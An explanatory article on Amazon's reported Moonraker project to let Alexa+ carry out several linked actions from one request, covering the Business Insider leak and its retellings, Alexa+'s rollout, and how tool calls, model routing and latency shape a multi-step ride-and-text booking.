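# Moonraker: Amazon's reported project to make Alexa carry out multi-step tasks

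## What are Alexa+ and AI agents?

Alexa is Amazon's voice assistant, introduced in 2014 and best known from the company's Echo speakers. Alexa+, a newer version announced in February 2025, is built around large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The older assistant answered questions and carried out single commands. Amazon presents Alexa+ as closer to an agent, which is software that takes a goal, such as getting an oven repaired, and chooses and performs the actions needed to reach it. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was developing a project codenamed Moonraker to let Alexa+ complete several linked actions from one request.

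### How the original Alexa handled a command

An Echo speaker has a microphone and software that waits for a wake word, normally "Alexa". When the software detects this word, the speaker starts recording and sends the audio to Amazon's cloud, where other software recognises the speech and infers what the user wants. Much of what Alexa could do came from "skills". *SkillVet* (2021), a study of skills in 11 national markets, compares them to phone apps, except that they run in the cloud and never on a device the user controls. A user opened a skill by name ("Alexa, open My Chef") and then spoke particular phrases to use its functions.

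The skill's developer had to define those functions in advance. Each one had a name (the "intent"), sample phrases that should trigger it, and "slots" for the parts that vary. *Examining user reviews of conversational systems* (2020) gives the example of High Low, a number-guessing game. Its developer listed "is it", "how about" and "could be", each followed by a number, as ways to make a guess. When a player said "how about forty", Alexa's software matched the words to the guessing intent, put 40 in the slot and passed both to the game. The developer also had to provide a web service that received these structured messages and replied to them, according to *Just ASK* (2017), Amazon's own account of the design. By November 2017, developers had released more than 25,000 skills that worked this way.

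The pattern suits requests that fit in one short sentence. It cannot determine that a request needs two functions, or pass the result of one to the other. Someone who wanted a restaurant table and then a ride there had to give two commands and remember the address for the second. People used Alexa more for simple tasks such as timers, sports scores and music than for buying things, according to *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

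### What language models changed

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text, such as an answer, a plan or an instruction for another program. Amazon (2026) explains that Alexa+ uses its own Nova models and models from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Because a model has learned from ordinary language, developers no longer have to foresee every phrase a user might say. For example, a user can say "I'm chilly" and Alexa+ will turn up the thermostat.

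A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. "Alexa, I'm chilly" is about half a dozen tokens. Companies that sell access to models often charge by the token. Training produces a model before its release, and inference means running the finished model to answer a request, so the cost of inference recurs each time a household asks a question. Large models usually run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once and mostly come from Nvidia. The GPUs sit in data centres, so a cheap speaker can deliver answers from a model far too large to fit inside it.

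A model by itself only produces text. To act outside the conversation, it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out. For a ride, the call might name a booking function and give a pickup point, a destination and a type of car. The ride company's software processes the request and returns a result, perhaps a fare or an error, which the model uses in its reply. A tool call is much like the old intent with its slots, but the system selects the function differently. The old design relied on the developer's sample phrases, whereas Amazon now tells developers that the AI reasoning in Alexa+ determines when and how to invoke their tools, based on what the customer wants.

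Once a model can make one call, it can make a second that uses the result of the first. When Amazon launched Alexa+, it gave the example of a user who asks for a lunch reservation at a favourite restaurant and wants a friend to know the plan. Alexa+ books the table and then texts the friend. This is a multi-step request, meaning one instruction that needs two or more actions. A later action often depends on an earlier result, as here, where the text cannot give the time of the lunch until the restaurant has accepted one.

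An agent is an AI system that goes further, pursuing a goal by choosing and taking actions in other software and checking the results as it goes. Alexa's home automation feature, Routines, can start the coffee pot, raise the bedroom lights and play music at seven every morning, but a Routine is not an agent because it performs the same list each day and has nothing to decide. Amazon (2025) illustrated the "agentic" side of Alexa+ with an oven repair. The assistant would navigate the web, find a repairer through Thumbtack (a marketplace for local tradespeople), sign in, arrange the visit and report back, all without supervision. If the first repairer had no free appointment, it would have to notice and try another. Amazon updated the announcement in July 2026 but still described the repair in the future tense, so the example is better evidence of what the company is aiming at than of what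 customers can rely on today.

### From preview to release

Amazon (2023) first showed an Alexa with a large language model at a product event on 20 September 2023. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that this was only a demonstration, and that technical and organisational problems had repeatedly delayed the release. Amazon announced Alexa+ under that name on 26 February 2025, with support for many older Echo devices, as Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025) noted. A free early-access programme followed in March, but it grew slowly, and the reviewer for Consumer Reports did not get in until October. Amazon released Alexa+ to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026).

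By then Amazon had begun launching Alexa+ abroad, starting with Canada. The dates and prices below for countries outside the United States come from Amazon (2026). The company plans to add more than ten countries in 2027.

| Country | Start of early access | Monthly price without Prime |
|---|---|---|
| United States | March 2025 (general release 4 February 2026) | $19.99 |
| Canada | 20 November 2025 (general release 11 June 2026) | C$27.99 |
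| Mexico | 22 January 2026 | 399 pesos |
| United Kingdom | 19 March 2026 | £19.99 |
| Italy | 15 April 2026 | €22.99 |
| Spain | 23 April 2026 | €22.99 |
| Germany and Austria | 7 May 2026 | €22.99 |
| France | 26 May 2026 | €22.99 |
| Brazil | 18 June 2026 | R$99.90 |
| Australia | 6 August 2026 | A$29.99 |
| India | 16 September 2026 | ₹2,000 |
| Japan | 29 October 2026 | ¥3,000 |

Alexa+ has left early access only in the United States and Canada. Elsewhere it is still free to anyone Amazon admits, and the prices take effect when early access ends in each country.

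Most American users will never pay the listed price, because members of Prime, Amazon's paid bundle of fast delivery, video and other benefits, get the full service at no extra charge. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reported that this was still the case on 20 October 2026. In India, members on the cheaper Prime Lite and Prime Shopping Edition plans will have to pay once early access ends. A separate American subscription to Alexa+ costs about $240 a year. Prime cost $139 a year when Amazon announced Alexa+, so at those prices it makes little sense to buy Alexa+ alone.

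People in the United States without Prime or a paid subscription can use text chat for free on Alexa.com and in the Alexa app, up to a usage limit. They can also use Alexa+ on compatible devices with Fire TV, Amazon's television software. Amazon dropped the Prime requirement for those devices on 19 August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV*. Some functions still require Prime or a subscription, including Routines and any use of Alexa+ on an Echo. Amazon also plans a dedicated Alexa+ hub for Fire TV. According to Rao (2026), in *Amazon is upgrading Alexa Plus with new features*, the company scheduled some of the Fire TV upgrades for November 2026 and the wide release of others for 2027.

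### What Alexa+ can do in late 2026

Booking a ride shows how a typical errand works. Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* describes a user who asks for a ride to the mall, links a rideshare account if they have not already done so, and answers questions about the options. Alexa books the ride only after the user confirms, and the rideshare company charges the card it has on file. If there is a cancellation fee, Alexa tells the user and cancels only if they agree.

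Alexa+ handles event tickets in much the same way. Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* says that Alexa asks follow-up questions about the date, venue and seats, then the ticket company emails the details and Alexa adds the event to the user's calendar. Users can also ask for an alert when seats in a given price range appear. Some partners may offer only search and alerts, since Amazon's general list of features describes the Ticketmaster link as a way to find tickets and get alerts, and does not mention paying for them.

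In the United States, Alexa+ books restaurants mainly through OpenTable and suggests other restaurants if the chosen place or time is unavailable, according to Amazon's *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*. It orders meals through Grubhub and Uber Eats, arranges household repairs through Thumbtack, and books hair or spa appointments through Vagaro. Fewer services are available abroad. Spain has the restaurant service TheFork, for example, but when Alexa+ launched in Japan, restaurant bookings, food delivery and ticket purchases were still only planned.

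Travel is the newest of these areas. Alexa+ can draw up an itinerary and revise it in conversation, according to Amazon's *About Travel Planning with Alexa+*, but booking the trip depends on partners that joined late. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, reported that Expedia would let users compare, book and manage hotel stays through Alexa+ from 2026, and by July T3's *Alexa+ just got a major free update* listed Expedia among the services Alexa+ already supported. Flights, trains and car hire are to come through the online travel agency eDreams ODIGEO. *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported on 8 October that this integration would roll out "in the coming weeks", so it was not yet available despite the headline.

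Alexa+ can act with the least user involvement in shopping, where Amazon controls the most of the process. In May 2026 Amazon combined Alexa+ with Rufus, its earlier shopping assistant, to make Alexa for Shopping, which any US customer can use in the Amazon app without Prime. It can buy an item when the price falls to a set level. It can also add a sunscreen to the cart if the price has dropped to $10 and the customer has not bought any in the past two months. Buy for Me, the publicly available feature closest to the agent in the oven story, completes purchases of eligible products from other retailers using the customer's main address and credit card.

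Alexa+ controls lights, locks, thermostats, robot vacuums and the cameras of Ring, Amazon's home-security brand. Users can set up Routines by describing them aloud, including conditional ones, such as closing the garage door in the evening if rain is likely.

Amazon is now trying to get other companies to supply more of these functions. On 23 July, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) introduced a set of tools for them. With one of these, makers of smart-home devices can upload a product's documentation or describe its features in plain language, and the software generates most of the connection to Alexa+. In Amazon's example, a user explains that a child's football shirt needs a deep clean but has a cold-wash label, and Alexa+ picks one of the washing machine's 30 cycles. Bosch, Whirlpool and iRobot are among the first brands.

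Amazon adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and use outside tools, for service companies. A company that already has an MCP server, the program that offers its tools to other assistants, can connect it to Alexa+ with few changes. The announcement also covered Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay a partner with the payment method stored in their Amazon account, so the partner does not have to build its own checkout for Alexa.

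These services have a long list of partners, but in July most had only planned their integrations. Lyft, Priceline, Canva and Virgin Atlantic were to start building with MCP later in the year, and Fandango, Taskrabbit and Atom Tickets planned to add purchases through Amazon Wallet during 2026. Any developer could build the old Alexa skills, but Amazon's *Build for Alexa+* limits the new programme to "select partners" who work directly with its team.

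## What did the July 2026 reports say about Moonraker, and what has been learned since?

Almost everything publicly known about Moonraker comes from one Business Insider article by Eugene Kim, published on or just before 8 July 2026. Kim drew on internal Amazon planning documents and at least one unnamed person. Amazon had not announced the project and declined to comment on it. The details below come mainly from The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*, the fullest retelling in English, and Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026). Miranda's Spanish account, *Así es Moonraker, el plan secreto de Amazon* (2026), adds the dates of some of the documents.

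### What Business Insider reported

Moonraker would let Alexa complete several linked actions from a single request, such as "book me a ride and text my friend". Alexa+ can already book the ride, but with Moonraker the user would not have to ask for the text separately. According to Miranda, the documents' term for this translates as "multi-request interactions".

The example could describe two different abilities. If the message only says that the user is on the way, Alexa has to recognise two commands in one sentence and carry out both, in either order. To include the arrival time, Alexa has to book the ride first, find the time in the ride company's reply and put it in the message. The retellings refer to "linked" or "related" actions, which suggests the second, harder ability, but "multi-request interactions" would cover both. The Next Web and Android Authority also compare Moonraker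 with agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that carry out whole workflows, which is much more ambitious than booking a ride and sending a text message.

The table below sets out what each claim rests on and how old the evidence was.

| Claim | Basis | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon is developing a project codenamed Moonraker to complete several actions from one request | Internal planning documents | Not stated |
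| Moonraker is the "highest cost" new initiative in Alexa+ | One planning document | Earlier in 2026 |
| Its GPU costs for 2026 would exceed $100 million | The same document | Earlier in 2026 |
| Amazon could delay the project or scale it back | The same document | Earlier in 2026 |
| Amazon lined up hundreds of Nvidia GPUs for it | Other documents | Late 2025 |
| Engineers tested it with a Claude Sonnet model for advanced reasoning and visual responses | Other documents | Late 2025 |
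| Some Amazon leaders think the team has overspent on Alexa's AI models | Not clear from the retellings | Not stated |
| The cost of running those models is a growing concern | An unnamed person | About July 2026 |

The claims about money are among the better supported because they come from a planning document rather than someone's recollection. But the document is good evidence only of what Amazon was planning at the time. Its figure of more than $100 million is a projection for a year that was far from over, and it also raised the option of delaying or shrinking the project to ease budget pressure. If Amazon took that option, it may never have spent the money.

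According to The Next Web, the document's phrase "highest cost" compares Moonraker only with other new initiatives in Alexa+. Answering existing users' everyday requests could still cost Amazon much more.

The figure of hundreds of GPUs and the $100 million projection come from different documents written months apart, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a valid price per GPU. Amazon may have wanted the GPUs for tests, and the projection may cover a wider release.

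Amazon's engineers were trying Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's lines of models, in late 2025, but a finished Moonraker might use a different model. A later Business Insider report, summarised on 24 July in TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), described Amazon moving Alexa+ requests from Claude to its own models at around the same time. The phrase "visual responses" most likely means answers that Alexa shows on a screen, such as an Echo Show's, but it could also include answers about images.

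The complaints about overspending concern the models behind Alexa in general. They make it more plausible that managers would seek savings in an expensive new project, but they are not evidence that anyone had decided to cut Moonraker. Amazon's refusal to comment is not evidence either way, since companies often decline to discuss leaked plans whether or not the leak is accurate.

### How retellings changed the story

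Several other outlets covered Moonraker within a day or so, which can make the story look better confirmed than it is. The Next Web, Android Authority, Miranda and Shopifreaks' *Amazon is building a secret Alexa AI agent called Moonraker* (2026) all credit Business Insider, and none describes a document or source of its own. If Business Insider misread a document, these articles probably all repeat the mistake.

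Some retellings also made the claims stronger. Android Authority opens with "internal disputes" over a $100 million "hardware bill" that could lead Amazon to scale the project back. In the other retellings, one document mentioned the option of delaying or shrinking the project and, separately, some leaders were unhappy about the cost of Alexa's models. Neither claim amounts to a dispute about Moonraker.

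"Hardware bill" is also a guess, because "GPU costs" might mean the price of buying processors, what Amazon's cloud division charges the Alexa team for using them, or the team's share of the cost of a data centre. Readers could also take "hardware" to mean the chips inside Echo speakers, which do a different job. Amazon (2026) says the AZ3 chip in the new Echo Dot helps the speaker detect conversation and filter out background noise. The GPUs mentioned in the Moonraker documents are Nvidia's and would normally be in data centres.

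In its headline, Shopifreaks called Moonraker Alexa+'s highest-cost initiative "at over $100M in GPU spend". The headline leaves out the word "new" and makes a projection sound like money already spent, although the article gets both points right. The article mentions Sonnet only as part of what Alexa already runs on, while The Next Web reports that engineers used a Sonnet model to test Moonraker, and both can be true. Miranda lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the current models in Alexa+, but no retelling identifies the version used in the Moonraker tests.

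Android Authority wrote in July 2026 that Amazon "is testing" the system and "is preparing" hundreds of GPUs. But the documents behind those statements dated from late 2025, so the tests could have ended or moved to another model months before the article appeared.

The Next Web and Android Authority also relay remarks by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about customers using Alexa+ more. Because Alexa+ is the assistant that Amazon has released, his remarks are not evidence about Moonraker's progress or whether Amazon still intends to fund it.

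### How new the idea was

Amazon had already advertised something very similar in February 2025. In its launch example for Alexa+, the assistant books a lunch and then texts a friend about it. The Moonraker example is the same, except that it involves a car instead of a restaurant.

Amazon had already claimed more than that for Alexa+ in 2025, when it presented the assistant as able to take a series of steps without an instruction for each one. Amazon said many companies have no API (a set of commands that one program accepts from another) covering everything a customer might want to do, so it had taught Alexa+ to go to a company's website and complete the task there, as in the oven repair.

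This makes it hard to tell what Moonraker would add. Miranda writes that Alexa+ needs a separate request for each action, and Android Authority likewise says that Moonraker differs from Alexa+ in being able to complete several connected tasks. If they are right, Amazon had not delivered its own launch example by July 2026. Alternatively, Alexa+ may handle some combinations of tasks that Amazon has prepared for, while Moonraker is meant to handle combinations that nobody planned. Tate (2026), in *Amazon is reportedly working on a more powerful agentic Alexa assistant*, writes more cautiously that the project would help Alexa handle multi-step tasks "more effectively". That seems the safest description, because it doesn't assume that Alexa+ can't handle them at all.

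Amazon wanted to make Alexa into an agent before it launched Alexa+. At the time, PYMNTS's *Amazon to Refashion Alexa Into AI Agent* relayed a report that the company wanted a "personalized concierge" that would suggest restaurants or set the bedroom lights to suit the user's sleep. Neither example needs a chain of actions across different services. Former employees blamed the delays mainly on the difficulty of combining the old Alexa's simple, predefined algorithms with language models, which are more powerful but less predictable. That difficulty also matters for chains of actions.

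In mid-2024 the Alexa team also seems to have lacked the chips and the access to Claude that the Moonraker documents describe. Research scientists who had worked on the new Alexa's language model told Fortune that Amazon did not have enough data or specialised chips. Former employees said that privacy concerns and internal politics had kept the team from using Claude, even though Amazon had invested $4 billion in its developer, Anthropic. By late 2025 the goal had changed little, but according to the documents, Amazon had lined up hundreds of Nvidia GPUs for Moonraker and was testing it with a Claude model.

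Leaked documents about Alexa have been a fair guide before. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) published details from more than a dozen pages of internal material, the newest only weeks old, which showed that staff were worried about latency (the delay before the assistant responds). Amazon announced Alexa+ about three months later. This is some reason to take the Moonraker documents seriously, but a weaker reason to expect a release. The 2024 documents concerned the main new version of Alexa, which Amazon had already shown in public, whereas Moonraker is an addition that Amazon has never mentioned and that its planners had considered delaying.

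### What has happened since July

No report naming Moonraker seems to have appeared after July 2026. As of early December, Amazon has not announced a product under that name, and there is no public evidence that it has cancelled the project.

The lack of news fits almost any outcome. Amazon may still be working on Moonraker at the original scale, or it may have cut the project down, which was an option in its planning document. It could also release the work without outsiders recognising it, since companies often drop internal names before a launch. In 2024, according to TechRadar's *Amazon might ask you to pay for the best Alexa*, current and former employees told Reuters about a project known inside Amazon as Banyan, whose more intelligent version was "Remarkable Alexa". The product Amazon announced the following year was called Alexa+.

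Of Amazon's later releases, the closest in time to the Moonraker story were the developer tools of late July, which iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) covered about two weeks after the story. Connections to more outside services, and a common way to pay them, would be useful to an assistant that has to combine services. But they would be just as useful to one that handles a single booking at a time, so we can learn little about Moonraker from them.

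Of the releases so far, the Fire TV upgrade that Amazon announced on 30 September sounds most like Moonraker, because it promised better reasoning. Rao called it the biggest update yet to Alexa+. The assistant would take account of awards, events and cultural references, use the viewer's subscriptions and watch history, and let people ask follow-up questions or return to old conversations. The upgrade was to come first to the second-generation Fire TV Stick 4K Max, the Fire TV Cube and some televisions, all in the United States.

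Amazon's example requests for the upgrade are all about finding something to watch. One is for shows that were nominated for the recent Emmys, the American television awards, but "got snubbed". Alexa presumably has to find the nominees and the winners, then remove the winners from the list. That takes several steps of reasoning, but the result is a list on a screen, and Alexa does not have to book anything, send a message or handle a refusal from another company.

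The accompanying upgrade to the Fire TV phone app comes slightly closer. A user can share an article that recommends films, and the assistant will gather the titles into a list. As Rao describes it, the user then adds titles to a watchlist. In the Moonraker example, Alexa would take that last step itself, in services that Amazon doesn't necessarily control.

None of the announced features shows that the Fire TV upgrade is Moonraker, and the two have different purposes. Better reasoning would help Moonraker, and the late-2025 tests reportedly used Claude for that reason, but almost every new model offers it.

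Two more candidates appeared in October. The planned holiday bookings through eDreams ODIGEO could involve several purchases, and Wilmot introduces them with an imagined request for a three-day trip to Benidorm. If Alexa turned that single request into a flight and a hotel on matching dates, that would be close to what the Moonraker documents describe. However, eDreams ODIGEO is a travel agency, and its own systems could match the dates. Alexa would then only need to pass on the request and report the result, which is simpler than linking the services of two unrelated companies.

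The other candidate is an Echo Studio speaker with a camera, which Amazon introduced on 28 October. It can recognise a box of cereal that someone holds up and help them reorder it. This links what the camera sees to a purchase, and it might resemble the "visual responses" in the Moonraker tests. But the order would go through Amazon's own shop, and the customer may well have to approve it, since Amazon describes the feature as help with reordering. Amazon also wrote that customers were now asking Alexa to do "more complex things", but it didn't define "complex". The phrase could cover a long question about a recipe as easily as a request to book a car and text a friend.

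## How does an assistant carry out several linked actions from one request?

Amazon has not published Moonraker's design, so outsiders can't say exactly how it would link a booking to a text message. Alexa+, which Moonraker would extend, is better documented. The fullest account is a talk about what Amazon learned from rebuilding Alexa around language models, given at re:Invent 2025, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud division. The speakers included Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+. Kazuya published a machine-generated transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, which gives the substance of the talk but may get individual words wrong.

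### From speech to a tool call

As soon as an Echo detects the wake word, Alexa+ looks up the user's account and the device's time zone in case the request needs them. After speech recognition, a language model makes a series of choices.

The model begins by choosing an "expert", Amazon's word for a group of systems, functions and instructions that handles one type of task. Rupanagudi, for example, asked Alexa to send an alert if nobody had fed the family's dog by noon. The experts for notifications, reminders and calendars all seem plausible for that request. Tran thought choosing the expert was probably the most important and difficult step, because the system can rarely recover from a wrong choice.

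Next, the model picks one of the expert's functions and fills in the details that function needs. For a reminder, these include the time, any condition, how often it repeats, who receives it and its message. Each choice can require another run of the model, and any mistake can spoil later steps.

The model makes these choices from a prompt, which contains its instructions, the available tools and facts about the household. Tran's team at first included sample requests, each paired with the correct function call. These helped, but accuracy fell once the engineers began adding a sample for every bug. Some samples contradicted each other, and others were irrelevant to most requests. A list of the lights in the house, for example, helps the model with "turn on the lights" but makes it worse at playing music. The team removed many samples and redesigned the functions so that their purpose was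 obvious without examples.

Linked requests make it harder to keep the model's prompt narrow. To book a ride and text a friend, the model needs facts about places, ride accounts and the user's contacts, but either task alone would require only some of these.

### How Alexa+ chooses a model

Amazon uses "routing" for both choosing an expert and choosing which model will do the work (model routing). Alexa+ gets its Nova and Claude models through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service that offers models from several developers. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), the router tries to match each request with the best model, weighing accuracy against the flow of the conversation.

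In Kazuya's transcript, Tran adds GPU cost and available capacity to the list of considerations. Amazon originally wanted to be able to swap models because the early ones were not good enough, and the team then found that it could keep swapping them in the released product. Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop", don't need a large language model at all. Neither does a question about a school timetable that a parent has emailed to Alexa as a PDF. A large model would have to read the whole document to answer it, so Alexa+ uses a smaller model built for the purpose.

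Amazon has not published the rule the router uses to decide. Tran said one option is to send a request to every model at once and keep the fastest, cheapest or most accurate answer. That uses a lot of GPU capacity, so Alexa+ combines methods.

A router may struggle to choose the right model for linked requests because their difficulty may not be clear at the start. "Book me a ride and text my friend" is short, and both parts are routine. A small model could usually manage it, but might handle it badly if the ride company had no cars. The system could choose a model again at every step, but each choice would take a little time.

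### How Alexa+ reaches other companies

Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, described three sets of tools for outside companies. The first connected Alexa+ to a company's API. The second let a company without a suitable API define the steps customers take on its website, and Alexa+ would carry them out there. The third let Alexa+ work with another company's agent, such as Suno's, which makes music.

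By July 2026, Amazon was offering service companies two main ways to connect to Alexa. One is the MCP toolkit, for companies that want to control their own tools and displays. The other is the Category SDK, a development kit with ready-made conversations for six kinds of service. Amazon's *Overview of the Category SDK* recommends that partners needing the shortest delay connect through predefined interfaces. Ride booking is the only category without this option, and ride companies connect through an MCP server instead.

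According to Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Client and App Lifecycle*, when a customer makes a request, Alexa+ reviews the conversation so far, extracts details such as times, and builds a focused prompt to help it select a tool. It then sends the tool call, which in Amazon's sample names a hotel-search function and specifies a city, two dates and two adults. The sample reply shows that the search succeeded but found no hotels, so the model still has to work out what to tell the customer.

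Websites are harder for an assistant to use than APIs because they are designed for people. The software for using them is Nova Act, an Amazon agent that interprets pages visually and fills in forms, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Pushes Alexa Into Full Agent Mode*, which summarises a Wired article. The agent has to find the right button on each page, and a redesign can move that button, whereas an API call doesn't depend on the page's layout.

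### Booking the ride and texting the friend

Suppose a user says, "Book me a ride and text my friend when I'll arrive." The steps below are based on Amazon's documentation for Alexa+, with inferences where the documentation has gaps, and Moonraker may work differently.

The assistant has to recognise two actions in the sentence and hear the last few words correctly. If the user says "when I'll arrive", the assistant should send a message now that includes the arrival time, but if the user says "when I arrive", it should wait and send the message on arrival.

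The destination and the friend's name are missing. Alexa+ is supposed to look for missing details in the context before it asks the user. A calendar entry for dinner with Sam might supply both. Otherwise Alexa has to ask for both, preferably in one question. A place name may also match several addresses, and the booking process in Amazon's *Ride Booking Category Add-ons* starts with a list of possible locations for the user to choose from.

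The assistant can now put the actions in order. It has to make the booking before it sends the message, because the message has to include the arrival time, but it can find Sam's phone number at any point before sending the message.

The ride company then returns the available types of car, with a fare and trip length for each. According to Amazon's *About Ride Booking with Alexa+*, the user can correct the drop-off address at this stage or ask for a car with room for six people and their luggage. Before booking, Alexa can show both addresses, the fare and the last four digits of the payment card. After booking, Alexa receives an order number and can track the ride.

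Alexa can't work out the arrival time from the "eta" in the ride company's reply alone. In Amazon's sample, a standard ride has an "eta" of 12 minutes. ETA usually means "estimated time of arrival", but here it is the length of the trip. If it is 6:00 and the driver is six minutes away, the user will arrive at about 6:18, but a model that read the "eta" as the time until arrival would tell Sam 6:12. The fields that Amazon requires for its ride-booking displays don't include the wait for the driver, so Alexa would depend on the ride company to add it. The wait can also change until a driver accepts the trip, which is another reason to book before writing the message.

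Alexa+ already asks for confirmation before it books a ride, and Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* require that customers always know what they are committing to. Users also review and confirm a draft before Alexa sends an email, according to Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+*. If texts worked the same way, the user would have to approve the ride and then the message, so making one request would save little effort compared with making two.

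A better assistant could ask once: "A standard car costs $12.50 and should get you there at about 6:18. Shall I book it and text Sam?" That permission should cover only small changes. If the car it books is 25 minutes away, the assistant should check again before sending anything.

The text message may have to go through the user's phone. Amazon's *Bluetooth Set Up for Text to Contacts with Alexa+* explains how to pair the phone with an Echo to do this. Bluetooth has a short range, so in that case Alexa would probably need to send the text before the user left the house. Alexa would then tell the user that the car was on its way and that Sam knew when to expect them.

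If no car is available, the assistant has no arrival time to send and must not send the message as planned. Its alternatives depend partly on the ride company's reply. Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide* asks partners to return errors that suggest a next step, such as other dates when a hotel is full. A ride company might similarly reply that it has no standard cars for 20 minutes but a larger one is six minutes away. Alexa could then offer the larger car, which would need new approval for the higher fare, or offer to tell Sam that the user will be late. Amazon's sample error for ride booking is less useful because it only reports that the company couldn't find a ride and suggests trying again in a moment.

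Things can also go wrong after the booking. If the text to Sam fails, the assistant should keep the ride and tell the user that Sam did not get the message. If the driver cancels after Sam has received the text, the assistant can't take the text back and would have to send a correction once it had found another car.

### Three designs

One way to organise these steps is to have the model list every action at once, leaving a blank in the message for the arrival time. Ordinary software then carries out the list and copies the time from the ride company's reply into the message. The model runs only once, which keeps the process fast and cheap, but it has to write the whole plan before any results come back. The plan can include an instruction to stop if there is no car, but it can't cover every reply that a ride company might send.

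In a loop, the model makes one tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. This design is the most flexible and best fits the usual idea of an agent. For example, if no standard cars are available, the model can look at the other options and suggest one to the user. However, the model has to run again after each result, with a prompt that gets longer as results accumulate, which adds delay and GPU cost. It also has more chances to make a mistake, such as repeating a booking or stopping too early.

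With a fixed workflow, programmers write the sequence in advance, and the model only interprets the request and fills in the details. The ready-made conversations in the Category SDK work much like this. For food orders, Amazon has separate operations for adding an item to the cart, creating a purchase, previewing it and submitting it, so the software can easily require a preview before the customer pays. Fixed workflows are quick and predictable, but each handles only the situations its programmers expected.

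That becomes a serious limit when a request spans different services. The Category SDK's six kinds of service and text messaging make seven kinds of action. Without repeats, these can form 42 ordered pairs and 210 ordered chains of three. Many would be useless, but Amazon would still struggle to write and maintain a workflow for every combination someone might want.

| Design | Runs of the model if all goes well | Speed and cost | If there is no car |
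|---|---|---|---|
| One list of all the actions | One | Fast and cheap | Stops, or asks the model for a new plan |
| Loop | One for each step | Slow and expensive | Can respond to the company's reply |
| Fixed workflow | One, to fill in the details | Usually the fastest and cheapest | Does what the programmers prepared |

Systems can combine these designs. For example, an assistant could book the car with a fixed workflow and use a model to decide how the booking and the message fit together. This would limit the slower, less predictable model to the step where flexibility is most useful. Amazon reportedly tested Moonraker with a Claude model for "advanced reasoning," but we can't tell from this which design it chose, because a strong model would help whether the assistant makes a single plan or works in a loop.

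### Why delay matters more in speech

In Kazuya's transcript, Rupanagudi says that even the original Alexa had to respond within a second or two to avoid an awkward pause. A chatbot can hide some of its delay by displaying words as it produces them or by showing that it is "thinking". A speaker without a screen has fewer ways to show that it is working, so after a few seconds of silence, a user may wonder whether Alexa heard the request and repeat it. If the request was for a ride, Alexa could book a second one.

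Even a short chain of actions can exceed Rupanagudi's limit. Suppose a loop has four steps: find Sam's number, get the ride options, book the car and send the message. If each step takes 1.5 seconds of model time and 0.5 seconds of service time, the total is 4 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 8 seconds.

These timings are illustrative, not measurements of Alexa+ or Moonraker. The half-second for the services is a realistic upper limit because Amazon requires partners' MCP servers to respond in under 500 milliseconds. The model time is an assumption. The total leaves out speech recognition, Alexa's final reply and the user's time answering questions. The model causes most of the delay, so the user would still wait six seconds even if every service responded instantly.

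Alexa has to ask for approval before it books the car, so the user would wait four seconds before the question and four after answering, rather than eight at once. Alexa could also say "I'm checking for cars" while it works. For some tasks, it only has to acknowledge the request quickly. When Rupanagudi asks about Daisy, Alexa replies immediately and can check the camera later. It can't put off a ride request as easily, because the user is waiting to approve the fare.

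### How Amazon has reduced the delay

Tran's team started with methods that software engineers had used long before language models. One was to run independent tasks at the same time. In the ride example, Alexa could look up Sam's number while it fetched the ride options, which would cut the total from eight seconds to six. Another was to begin before the user finished speaking, since "Book me a ride" is enough to identify the ride-booking expert. Looking up the account as soon as Alexa hears the wake word also saves a little time.

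These methods helped but were not enough. According to Tran, the biggest improvement came from running the model fewer times. The team combined small functions into larger ones, so that one decision by the model could start work that had previously needed several. Amazon now gives its partners similar advice. For example, a hotel search should accept the city, dates, price limit and parking requirement in one call, instead of using three separate tools to list destinations, find hotels and filter them. At two seconds per call, that would cut the search from six seconds to two seconds.

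Applying the same idea to the whole ride request would save more time. If the model planned all four actions in one 1.5-second run, and the two lookups ran together, the services would add three half-seconds, for a total of three seconds. In practice the saving would be smaller, because a longer plan takes longer to write. The weakness of planning everything at once is that the model could not revise the plan after seeing the ride company's reply.

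The team also strictly limited how much the model wrote. In Kazuya's transcript, Tran says the models the team used took orders of magnitude longer to produce an output token than to process an input token. Models often make better decisions if they first write out their reasoning, but Tran advised against leaving this on in a released product. For example, a model that writes 100 tokens a second needs 0.3 seconds for a 30-token tool call. Writing 300 tokens of reasoning first would add three seconds.

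This advice fits poorly with the reported tests of Claude for Moonraker, since written reasoning seems most likely to help with linked requests. Amazon could use such reasoning only for difficult requests or when something goes wrong, but it has not said whether it plans to.

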